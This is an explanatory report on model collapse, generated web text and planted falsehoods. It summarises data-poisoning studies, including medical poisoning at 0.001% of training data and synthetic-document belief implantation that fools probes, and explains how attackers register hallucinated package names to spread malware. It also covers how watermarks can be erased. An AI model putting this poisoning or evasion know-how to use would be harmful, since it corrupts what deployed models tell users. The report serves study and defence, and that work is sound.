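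FineWeb's filters remove most such pages. Researchers rebuilt the filters and applied them to archived pages from the maze, and 3% passed. The snapshot held 34 of these pages, so about one would be expected to pass, and one did. But the filters select for writing quality, so a fluent travel article with an invented ferry timetable would pass far more easily than nonsense about the Red Sox.

### What planted falsehoods do to a model

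Researchers add known falsehoods to training data to find out how much false text it takes to change a model's answers. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, in a study summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the corrupted models still did well on standard tests.

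The false text made up only 0.001% of the dataset, or one part in 100,000, but it concerned selected medical topics. Suppose that correct text about one drug makes up 0.004% of a dataset, and someone adds false text about it amounting to another 0.001%. A fifth of the training text about that drug is then false. The study therefore shows that a deliberate attack on a narrow topic can work, but not that the same amount of false text scattered over thousands of subjects would do similar harm.

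Other researchers fine-tune a model on generated documents that all treat one false claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether the model would use the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

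Across 24 false claims, the model usually applied what it had learned, unless the claim was absurd. When the researchers warned the model that its training had included something false and told it to reason from first principles, it gave only slightly fewer false answers. Most of the claims also persisted after four rounds of argument with another model. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning before answering made almost no difference.

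Models learned false claims less firmly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. Models may learn errors from web text more firmly, because an invented page number or a wrong opening year is plausible.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the model with probes like those used to filter Mistral's biographies. For most claims, the probes classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. A filter based on such probes would therefore probably keep a falsehood that the model had learned this thoroughly.

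In these experiments, far more documents supported each false claim than support most false claims on the web. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) similarly used 10,000 documents for each fact in its main comparison models. The documents also agreed with one another, whereas correct pages on the web contradict many errors.

### A false story with a truthful control

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used a smaller dose of misinformation and compared it with training on true text. They took Facebook posts from January 2020 that reported over 180 arrests for arson during the Australian bushfires. Police in New South Wales had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

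Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on a 256,000-token text in which 100 misleading passages about fires made up 1.76% of the total. They trained other copies of the model on the same text with the passages either corrected or replaced by neutral text. They trained each version three times and asked every resulting model for 12 summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires.

In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts said that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were replies to prompts that didn't mention arson. The count ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 across the three runs, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the difference from the controls is large. Some models also no longer gave the figure of 183 but still repeated the story about arson, which a test that checked only the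 number would have missed.

A second experiment shows how much the measured damage depends on the test. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. The models also played a game in which they answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities as the capital. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for these models than for models trained on true statements.

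Accuracy in the game nevertheless fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because inconsistent answers often led to a third city. In Gemma-2-9B, answers naming the false capital rose by 10.3 points, while accuracy fell by 26.4 points. Counting only repetitions of the planted falsehood would therefore have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

The damage from training on false capitals barely showed up on MMLU, a general exam. Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower after that training, but a control model trained on true capitals lost almost as much, and the two differed by only 0.31 points. Most of the loss therefore came from forgetting during further training rather than from the false statements.

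### How large an effect should we expect?

With the same invented values as before and a synthetic fraction of 0.24, the share that Visokay and colleagues found on the web, the simple recursion gives a long-run error rate of 5.9%, compared with 5% without synthetic text.

So even if a developer trained on the whole web without filtering it, the average error rate might rise by only about one percentage point. Improvements in the models could easily hide a change of that size. The average could also hide a much larger increase on obscure subjects, where a few generated pages may outnumber the correct ones.

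### Package hallucinations in 2024 and 2026

Package hallucinations are easier to track over time than most false statements because a program can check whether a package exists. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Aleksandr Churilov tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 with the prompts from a 2024 study. The models wrote 199,840 answers to programming questions in April 2026. In November, Churilov checked the package names against PyPI and npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript, and counted a name as hallucinated if no package with that name had existed when the model wrote it.

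This check replaced an older one that used fixed lists of packages from the 2024 study. The older check also counted many correct lines of code as errors. For example, "import yaml" is correct Python, but the package it loads is installed under the name PyYAML. The correction lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

| Model | Hallucinated package mentions, new check | Same answers, older check |
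|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.80% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.89% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 6.10% |

In the 2024 study, commercial models averaged 5.2%, and the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. The new check puts the 2026 models at 4.5% on average, and the older check puts them at 5.6%. The 2024 figures probably contain the same mistakes as the older check, so 5.6% is probably the better figure to compare them with. However, the older check slightly overstates the newer models' rates because its lists lack recently registered packages. Allowing for both problems, leading models seem to have become neither much better nor much worse.

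Open models appear to have improved, from an average rate of 21.7% in 2024 to 4.80% for DeepSeek V3.2 in 2026, but the 2026 figure comes from a single leading model. Churilov warns that smaller open models may still have rates like those of 2024. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so some newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look too low.

If models were learning invented package names from one another through the web, different models should increasingly invent the same ones. All five models invented 104 of the same names, and of the 1,005 names that DeepSeek V3.2 or GPT-5.4-mini invented, 344 came from both. Generated tutorials could have spread these names, but so could human tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name. Models might also make the same mistakes independently. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package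 name by a single edit, which fits that explanation quite well.

Attackers can exploit these errors by registering an invented package name and uploading malware under it. Real packages appeared under 25 of 2,282 hallucinated names within about six months, and at least one of the packages was malicious. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware that the registries later removed.

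### Why a trend in errors doesn't reveal its cause

A flat error rate could equally mean that generated web text did no harm or that better training made up for the harm. Churilov proposes three reasons why the range of rates narrowed: open models caught up, developers had already cleaned their data about package names as well as they could, and their post-training methods had become more alike. None of these involves generated web text, and the study can't test them. It also can't explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model from the same company.

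Training a model to abstain can change its error rate much more than generated text on the web is expected to. For example, GPT-5-mini had a far lower error rate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, mainly because it declined to answer most of the questions, so the difference is very weak evidence of what either model had learned from the web.

Search tools also complicate the question, because an assistant that looks things up can correct an error from its training or pick up a new one from the page it reads. In 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading websites. Tian and Rizoiu point out that the choice of sources caused this problem, not training. A user who sees only the answer usually can't tell which of the two is at fault. Churilov didn't test models that could search, so the package rates may be too high for coding assistants that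 check a registry first.

Microsoft's Phi models learned from large amounts of synthetic text, but Microsoft commissioned that text, so they are a poor guide to the effects of generated text that crawlers pick up by accident. In the SYNTH team's test, about 77% of Phi-4-mini's claims that Wikipedia could settle were correct, compared with 66% for the small Qwen3 and 83% for OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE. This ranking could reflect size, since Qwen3 is much smaller than Phi-4-mini and the other two have more parameters in total.

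Developers of the leading commercial models keep their training mixtures secret, so outsiders don't know how much recent web text these models were trained on, how much of it the filters removed, or how often the rest appeared in training. A developer might use mostly web pages from before 2022 and add large amounts of its own checked synthetic text. The synthetic share of its training data would then be far above the web's 24%, although almost none of that synthetic text would come from the generated pages that Pew and others have counted.

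## How can collapse be detected in a model that still sounds fluent?

The most reliable way to detect collapse in a fluent model is to test every generation on the same factual questions and score the rare facts separately. Perplexity, variety and confidence are easier to measure and sometimes change earlier, but none measures whether the model's statements are true.

### Why average scores can improve while rare knowledge disappears

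Perplexity can improve while a model loses rare facts, because it averages over all the tokens in a text and most tokens are common. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a test text concern rare facts, and a new model makes those tokens 100 times less probable than the old one did and all the others 10% more probable. Its perplexity falls by about 5%, although it has practically lost the rare facts.

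Accuracy can hide a loss in the same way. If a tenth of the questions are about rare facts and accuracy on those drops from 40% to 10%, the overall score drops by only 3 points, and a gain of 3.3 points on the other questions would cancel the drop. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got better at problems about money and worse at algebra and scheduling. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites theoretical work in which collapse cuts off the rare end of the distribution instead of thinning everything evenly, so monitoring has to test the rare end specifically.

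### Perplexity on human text and on the model's own text

For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. Keisha and colleagues computed it both on a fixed set of Wikipedia text and on text the model had just written. If the first figure rises while the second stays flat, the model is drifting away from human writing but still finds its own writing easy to predict.

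In a run on purely synthetic text, perplexity on the model's own text was stable from generation 5 to generation 10, although the model was repeating the same few words by generation 8. A model that endlessly repeats a phrase can predict it almost perfectly, so perplexity on the model's own text is nearly useless as the only test for collapse.

Perplexity on human text is a better indicator, but it's a weak test of factual knowledge because it averages over all tokens. In the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931", only the tokens of the date depend on knowing when the bridge opened.

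### Entropy and variety

Shannon entropy measures how varied the words in a text are:

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w),

where p(w) is the share of the text made up by the word or token w. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally common words that would be just as varied. When Keisha and colleagues trained on ordinary Wikipedia text, entropy fell from 4.2 to 2.5, equivalent to a drop from about 67 equally common words to 12. With the text about religion, it fell only from 3.5 to 3.3, or from about 33 words to 27.

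This measure ignores word order and truth. Changing every date in a text to a wrong one might not change the score, and a string of random symbols could score higher than good prose.

Other researchers apply the same formula to the model's next-token probabilities and average the result over many positions. This entropy falls when the model becomes surer of what comes next, even if it has lost no facts. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, trained Qwen3-1.7B for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions. Entropy on those answers fell by 60% between the first set and the fifth, but accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions fell only from 57.3% to 56.7% over the five rounds. Most of the fall in entropy came from training on each answer twice, and the rest from a sampling setting that discarded unlikely tokens. In a single run without either,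 entropy stayed flat.

Repetition is easier to measure, because it requires only the text. One common measure is

Distinct-3 = different three-word sequences / all three-word sequences.

A 100-word passage that just repeats "the neighboring kingdoms of" contains 98 three-word sequences but only four different ones, so it scores 4%.

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, estimates entropy from repeated phrases of any length:

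Ĥ = n log₂ n / Σ Λᵢ.

Here n is the number of words, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word i that has not appeared earlier in the document. Repetition makes these phrases longer and the estimate lower. Mitchell fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for six generations on its own documents and compared this estimate with the model's next-token entropy. The two tended to move together on 30 of 39 topics, with a moderate average correlation of 0.45. When a model repeatedly rephrased existing texts instead, both measures fell on average but no longer gave similar rankings of which texts were more varied. The estimate would be a poor choice for short answers because it is biased on short texts, which is why Mitchell discarded documents shorter than 1,500 words.

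A model can also vary its wording while repeating the same ideas. To detect this, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, use a separate program that turns each response into 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that responses with similar meanings get similar numbers. They put the embeddings in the columns of a matrix M and track

log det(M Mᵀ),

with a correction for the number of responses. The determinant is the product of 384 eigenvalues, which measure how far the responses spread in different directions. If the responses become alike, some eigenvalues shrink towards zero and the logarithm drops sharply.

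After 50 generations, the measure had dropped by 151 when each generation restarted from the original model and by 1,537 when each continued from the last. Averaged over 384 directions, the typical eigenvalue shrank to about two-thirds of its original size with restarts and to about 2% without them. A more conservative version of the measure, which allows for unsampled responses, dropped by only 2 without restarts, so it would not have detected the collapse.

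This method needs only a model's responses, so outsiders could apply it to a commercial system. But like other measures of variety, it can't detect false statements.

### Gibberish scores and first-choice answers

A gibberish classifier is a small model that grades text for coherence. The one Keisha and colleagues used has four grades: noise, word salad, mild gibberish and clean. A falling score means the text is breaking down, but by then the collapse is usually obvious to a reader. The score doesn't catch wrong answers written in clean English, such as "Escaping oppression at home", the Gemma model's answer about Spanish motives in America.

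They also calculated the greedy rate:

greedy rate = answers in which every token was the model's first choice / all answers.

A rise in the share of answers made up entirely of the model's first-choice tokens suggests that the model is choosing among fewer alternatives. The share rises whether the model has learned the right answers or settled on wrong ones. It also depends heavily on answer length. If each token has a 95% chance of being the first choice, a five-token answer consists entirely of first choices 77% of the time, and a 50-token answer only 8% of the time. A model that starts giving shorter answers will therefore appear more certain.

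### Calibration

The usual measure of calibration sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where group b contains n_b of the N answers. A rise means that confidence has become a worse guide to accuracy. A low value doesn't mean that the model knows much, since a model that is 25% confident in every answer and gets 25% right has an ECE of zero.

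Sumit and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) can be misleading when the original model is badly calibrated. Their original model had an average confidence of 96.3% but an accuracy of only 57.3%, so it had little room to become more overconfident, and ECE rose by only 0.015 over five rounds. They therefore rescaled the original model's confidence to match its accuracy and applied the same rescaling to the later models. After rescaling, average confidence ended 4.9 percentage points too high.

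Accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, a larger change than the average, so someone who trusted only these answers would get 50% more errors. This group contains only 120 questions, but a related measure that gives extra weight to confident answers fell clearly in all three runs.

It's less clear that calibration gives an early warning. Sumit and colleagues tested whether it worsens before accuracy does, and only one of their three runs supported this. *Continual Calibration* (2026) gives stronger evidence, though its models were fine-tuned on a series of tasks, not on their own output. These models gave sets of possible answers that were supposed to include the right one at a chosen rate. On average, the actual rate fell 3.4 times as much as accuracy.

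### Which indicators moved first in the Gemma experiments?

In Keisha and colleagues' run on purely synthetic text, the early signs of collapse were a rapid fall in word entropy and a sharp rise in perplexity on Wikipedia. A judge model's score for the meaning of the answers reached its minimum by generation 5. The model's continuations of Wikipedia passages still read fairly well at that point, and obvious loops appear in the example from generation 8, so anyone who judged the model by its continuations would have noticed the problem late.

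With 25% synthetic text, collapse was harder to detect. Text perplexity fell before it rose, so the early trend could have been mistaken for improvement. On the question about Spanish motives, the model assigned its answer a probability of 0.945 in generation 4, when it was still right, and 0.936 in generation 6, when it was wrong. Monitoring average confidence would hardly have revealed the change.

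The question about Buddhist hand gestures gave more warning. In the run on ordinary Wikipedia text, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.844 in generation 4 to 0.714 and then 0.660, before the model switched its answer to "religious clothing" in generation 10. Tracking the probability of the *correct* answer may therefore reveal a loss before accuracy does, but two questions are very little evidence.

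Keisha and colleagues used another model to estimate whether the reference answer implied the collapsing model's answer. Late in the purely synthetic run, this score improved even though the answers had become long gibberish, because the gibberish happened to share words with the reference answers. They call this an "entailment illusion", and it's a good reason to check a sample of answers by hand.

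### Can falling entropy give an early warning?

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, proposes an alarm that goes off when next-token entropy over a fixed set of prompts falls below half its original value. Zhang counts a collapse as visible once perplexity has permanently risen above five times its lowest value so far. In five runs with a small model trained on TinyStories, the alarm always went off before the collapse was visible, by a median of two generations.

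Zhang also trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, once without any safeguard and once with 10% real text in every later generation.

| Generation | Entropy, no safeguard | Perplexity, no safeguard | Entropy, 10% real | Perplexity, 10% real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
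| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without a safeguard, perplexity improved for two generations while entropy was already falling, a pattern that makes early collapse easy to miss. However, some of the fall in entropy may have been ordinary learning, since a model also becomes more certain as it learns its material better. In the TinyStories runs, the synthetic share rose gradually and reached 100% only in generation 4. If GPT-2 followed the same schedule, it was still learning from a good deal of real text in generation 2.

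How much warning entropy gives depends on the thresholds. By Zhang's definitions, the entropy alarm goes off in generation 4 and the collapse becomes visible in generation 7. But perplexity had doubled from its lowest point by generation 4, so a perplexity alarm set at twice the minimum would have gone off at the same time.

The run with 10% real text also seems to have produced a false alarm. Entropy fell below half its original value in generations 2 and 3, but perplexity never rose above 34.0 and ended lower than it began. Falling entropy is a good reason to run a factual test, but it is not enough to conclude that a model has collapsed.

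Early detection matters because collapse may become harder to repair over time. In one TinyStories run, Zhang briefly trained models from different generations on text that was 0.5% real. Perplexity fell to 57 for the generation 4 model, but only to 124 for the generation 8 model. With 10% real text and longer training, all the models recovered to about 37–41.

### Tracking several models at once

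Models on the web also read text written by other models, so monitoring one model could miss that a group of models is becoming more alike. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, simulated such a group with chat models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models shared a pool that began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the pool and wrote 40 one-sentence answers about the future of Bitcoin. One answer from each model then joined the pool, so by the end 90% of the posts were synthetic.

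They averaged the embeddings of each model's answers and measured the distance between every pair of models. The combined distance is

‖D‖ = √(Σ Dᵢⱼ²),

where Dᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. It fell from about 20 to about 5. By the end, the answers were nearly identical in meaning, both between models and within each one.

No model was retrained, so the models converged by reading posts, which isn't model collapse in the usual sense. The synthetic posts may not explain all of the convergence. Each model read 10 posts at the start and about 100 at the end, and large random samples from the same pool resemble each other more than small ones do. A control with a growing pool of human posts would separate the effect of synthetic text from the effect of sample size. The experiment also doesn't measure hallucination, because nobody can check the Bitcoin predictions yet and the three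 models could converge on a true statement as easily as on a false one.

### How many questions does a monitor need?

Accuracy on a fixed set of facts is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. It's the most direct of these indicators, but small tests make it very noisy. If a model gets 60% of 100 questions right, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. A fall to 57% would be invisible.

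Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to choose the size of a test in advance. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 57%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each model answers a different set of questions, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200 questions.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. With 100 questions per model, the developer could reliably detect only falls of about 19 points or more.

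Giving both models the same questions removes much of the noise, because a hard question is usually hard for both. What matters then is q, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − 0.03²) / 0.03².

The developer needs about 1,700 questions if q is 20%, and about 900 if q is 10%. Asking each question several times also helps. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

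Ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten independent questions. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses one public leaderboard comparison and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

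Scoring rare facts separately can reduce the number of questions needed far more than any of these refinements. In the earlier example, accuracy on rare facts fell from 40% to 10%, which lowered the overall score by 3 points. Detecting that 3-point drop takes thousands of questions, but about 30 questions on rare facts per model are enough to detect the drop in rare-fact accuracy.

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. A developer who runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of at least one. Keeping the overall chance near 5% requires a stricter threshold for each test and about 70% more questions.

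A detector that goes off more often will catch more real collapses, so detectors should be compared at the same false-alarm rate. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) tested detectors on stock-market data and film recommendations, and required a false-alarm rate between 3% and 7%. None met this requirement, and Mullett's own detector never went off. Mullett did not run this comparison on language models, where it would be just as useful.

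### Keeping the test independent of the loop

A test for collapse can mislead if it contains generated text. Suppose a developer measures perplexity on recent web pages, some of which are generated. A collapsed model may predict those pages especially well, which would improve its score despite the collapse. The developer should therefore choose human-written text and questions before training the first generation of the model, preferably from before ChatGPT's release, and leave them unchanged. The questions should concern facts that don't change, such as when a bridge opened, rather than facts that do, such as who is mayor.

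Test questions and their answers can also leak into the synthetic training text, and the model may then keep those facts while losing thousands of others that nobody tests. Searching the training text for exact copies won't find reworded questions, so it helps to keep some of the test private.

The developer should decide in advance which facts count as rare, for example by how often they appear in the original training text, and should count wrong answers separately from "I don't know" answers. Gu and colleagues keep the prompts, sampling settings and embedding program fixed, because a change in any of these could be mistaken for a change in the model.

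If another model grades the answers, it should not have been trained on the loop's output. A judge trained on that text may have learned the false claim that the bridge opened in 1913 and mark that answer correct. Keisha and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge Gemma's answers. Both models come from Google and may share some errors, but the judge had not been trained on the loop's output. Giving the judge human-written reference answers reduces the risk further, and people should check a sample of its grades in every generation.

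Before relying on the whole procedure, the developer can run it on two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test. If the procedure reports a change much more often than the chosen false-alarm rate, the procedure is faulty. The developer can then run the training loop several times, alongside a control trained on human text, to help separate the effect of synthetic text from chance and ordinary forgetting.

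## How can generated text be screened or made safer before training?

Developers can screen training text by whether a person or a model wrote it, or by whether it is true. An authorship detector that works correctly would keep a human-written page that gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, and remove a chatbot's correct summary of a museum's page. Removing generated text protects variety and removes some falsehoods, but only checking the claims themselves can make training text more accurate than human writing. Researchers have also changed the training procedure so that generated text does less damage, though they have mostly measured variety and perplexity rather than factual accuracy.

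### What each test can remove

Suppose models wrote 35% of the claims in a collection of text, and that 10% of the generated claims and 3% of the human ones are false. The overall share of false claims is

0.35 × 10% + 0.65 × 3% ≈ 5.5%.

Now suppose a detector catches 90% of the generated text and wrongly discards 5% of the human text. Of every 100 original claims, 3.5 generated and 61.75 human ones remain, and the share of false claims falls to

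(3.5 × 10% + 61.75 × 3%) / 65.25 ≈ 3.4%.

Even a perfect detector couldn't bring the error rate below 3%, because all the errors in human-written text would remain. Filtering by authorship is also wasteful, because about 91% of the claims the detector discards in this example are true.

Even a fairly poor truth check can do better. The checks in the table discard 5% of true claims and catch human-written and generated falsehoods equally often.

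| Screen | False claims in what remains | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.5% | 100% |
| the authorship detector | 3.4% | 65% |
| a perfect authorship detector | 3.0% | 65% |
| truth check that catches half of false claims | 2.9% | 93% |
| truth check that catches 80% | 1.2% | 91% |
| the 80% check, only on text the detector flags | 3.0% | 96% |

The detector in the last row flags about 35% of the claims, including 60% of the false ones, so it may be better used to choose which claims to check first. A developer who doesn't have the resources to check every claim could start with the flagged ones and keep those that pass the check.

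### How detectors and watermarks work

Many detectors rely on generated text being unusually predictable. A model generates text by picking likely tokens, so a second model will usually assign those tokens high probability too. *SynthSentry* describes several detectors of this type. GLTR shows how highly a model ranks each token. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and measures how much less probable it becomes, since a model's own wording tends to be more probable than slight variations on it. Binoculars compares a passage's perplexity under two closely related models, which helps to correct for prompts that call for surprising text. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of generated and human-written text.

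Predictable text doesn't always come from a model, however. Contracts and clinical notes repeat stock phrases, so a careless detector may discard them.

A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer adds while the model is writing. In a common scheme, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In 200 tokens of human text, about 100 should come from the favoured half by chance. A count of 130 is

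(130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2

standard deviations above that, which should happen in only about 1 in 90,000 human passages.

False alarms are therefore rare, at least for long passages. But a watermark works only if the model's developer adds it and shares the key or a detection tool, and heavy rewording can erase it. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that few developers have adopted watermarks, so a missing watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote a web page. Detecting a watermark also doesn't help establish whether the page is true.

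### Do detectors work as training filters?

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested a detector in a training loop where human and generated text was not labelled. They trained three small classifiers on text from 27 language models. The best, ModernBERT, had an AUC of 0.986, meaning it gave a random generated text a higher score than a random human one 98.6% of the time. On subjects and a model (GPT-4) that were absent from its training data, its AUC fell to 0.943 and its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.1%.

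That drop increases the loss of human text more than it increases the share of false claims. If the detector in the example above caught 86% of generated text and wrongly discarded 14% of human text, 3.6% of the remaining claims would be false instead of 3.4%. But the developer would lose nearly three times as much human text, perhaps including the only page that gives a bridge's opening year.

Drayson and colleagues avoided outright deletion. They drew training passages at random, giving passage i the weight

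wᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)^b / Σ (1 − qⱼ)^b,

where q is the detector's estimate that a model wrote the passage and b controls how strongly the draw favours human-looking text. With b = 2, a passage with q = 0.5 is 25 times as likely to enter the training set as one with q = 0.9. No passage could enter more than ten times.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million) on Wikipedia text, then on mixtures of human and generated text for nine more generations. Compared with training on everything, weighted sampling lowered the final perplexity by between 1.5% and 25.7%. The largest improvement is an outlier, as the other eleven were all below 8%.

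When half the text was human, weighted sampling gave better results than a perfect detector that removed all generated text. Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen synthetic text has value. Another possible explanation is that their method trained the model for longer. It drew 1.5 times as many passages as the whole pool contained, or three times as many as the human half. If the model trained only on human text made a single pass over it, that model had a third as much training.

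The paper also reports better "accuracy", meaning the share of next tokens that a model predicts correctly. Nobody tested whether the models stated more true facts.

*SynthSentry* tests a different idea, which is to score a whole collection of documents, or a slice of one, instead of judging each passage. It uses three measurements: how varied the vocabulary is, how sharply the frequency of phrases drops off towards the rare end, and how much three small language models disagree about the text's predictability. The score is

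s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where f holds the three measurements, μ holds their averages in clean text from before generated text became common, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. A high score means that the collection is far from ordinary human text, after allowing for measurements that tend to rise and fall together.

For text from four small generators, the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Each test compared only 12 human documents with 12 generated ones, and repeated runs differed by 0.05 to 0.15, so these figures can't show which generator is hardest to detect. Another test ranked collections by their synthetic fraction. Vocabulary alone had a rank correlation of 0.969 with the true order, compared with 0.930 for the combined score. The synthetic text consisted of repetitive handwritten templates, which are easy to spot by vocabulary. Detecting fluent text from a modern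 chatbot might require the other two measurements, but the study didn't test this.

Setting the threshold mattered as much as choosing the measurements. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean samples, the method flagged 21% of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical ones. When the researchers set the threshold on a separate set of clean samples, the method flagged between 4% and 7% of clean samples of every type. Most of these "human" samples also came from templates, so the rates for real contracts or medical notes remain unknown.

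The full score also takes a long time to compute. On one processor core, the three language models took roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens, while the two simpler measurements took less than three. Running the models only on borderline slices cut computing time by 62%. Graphics processors would be much faster, but the researchers had none.

In a very small test of factual recall, researchers hid eight invented facts in a collection that was 70% synthetic, used a filter to remove the most suspicious slices, and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. With nothing removed, the model recalled all eight facts when the synthetic text came from templates and seven when it came from a language model, so the filter had almost no damage to repair. When they removed 75% of the slices, recall fell to six and five facts respectively, because the filter had begun to delete the documents that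 contained them. A developer who removes more text than models wrote will lose human knowledge.

### Ways to check a claim

The most direct way to check whether a text is true is to split it into claims and look for each one in a trusted source, as the external filter for Mistral's biographies did with Wikipedia. The developer must decide what to do with claims that the source doesn't mention. Suppose a generated page names an architect for the bridge and Wikipedia names none. A filter that removes only contradicted claims will keep the name, which may be invented. A stricter filter, which keeps only supported claims, will remove the name even if it is correct. The stricter filter is safer against hallucination, but it removes obscure facts most often, and model collapse already puts those facts at risk.

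A knowledge graph makes the comparison more mechanical. It stores facts as links between things, such as "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes". A program extracts the same kind of link from a sentence and looks it up. In their data-poisoning study, Alber and colleagues used biomedical knowledge graphs this way to check a model's answers. The same lookup could in principle screen training text, but they did not use it for that. Repeating a falsehood on the web doesn't change a graph's links, which is an advantage over a language model. But a graph covers only the relationships that somebody has entered, and these probably don't include the opening years of small-town bridges.

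Developers can also check a generated claim without consulting a source, by asking the generator the same question several times. A model that is guessing tends to give different answers. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A program groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "1931" and "it opened in 1931", and calculates the Shannon entropy of the groups. If nine answers out of ten give 1931 and one gives 1913, the entropy is 0.33. If the ten answers split 4, 3, 2 and 1 among four different years, it is 1.28, and the developer would discard the claim. This check would have caught DeepSeek-V3's guesses about Kalai's birthday, since its three answers all gave different dates.

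But a model can be consistently wrong. The Llama model that Slocum and colleagues trained on false baking instructions would presumably give the wrong temperature nearly every time. Semantic entropy would then be close to zero, and the falsehood would pass the screen.

Finally, a developer can use another language model to judge the text. A judge model can be applied to almost any text, including text on subjects with no convenient database. How well it works depends on what it has learned and how much its errors overlap with the generator's.

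### When the checker has learned the same falsehood

A check removes a false claim only if the checker has better information about that claim than the generator had. Judge models may not, because they are often trained on much the same web pages as the models they judge. Checking against Wikipedia can fail in the same way if a generated error has already entered an article.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If two judges each miss 20% of false claims independently, only 4% will get past both. If they have learned the same falsehoods, the full 20% will. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites research on panels of judge models that found correlated errors, caused partly by shared features of their training. A standard way to express this is the effective number of judges,

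n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about 1.7 independent ones. A unanimous verdict from five such models is much weaker evidence than it looks.

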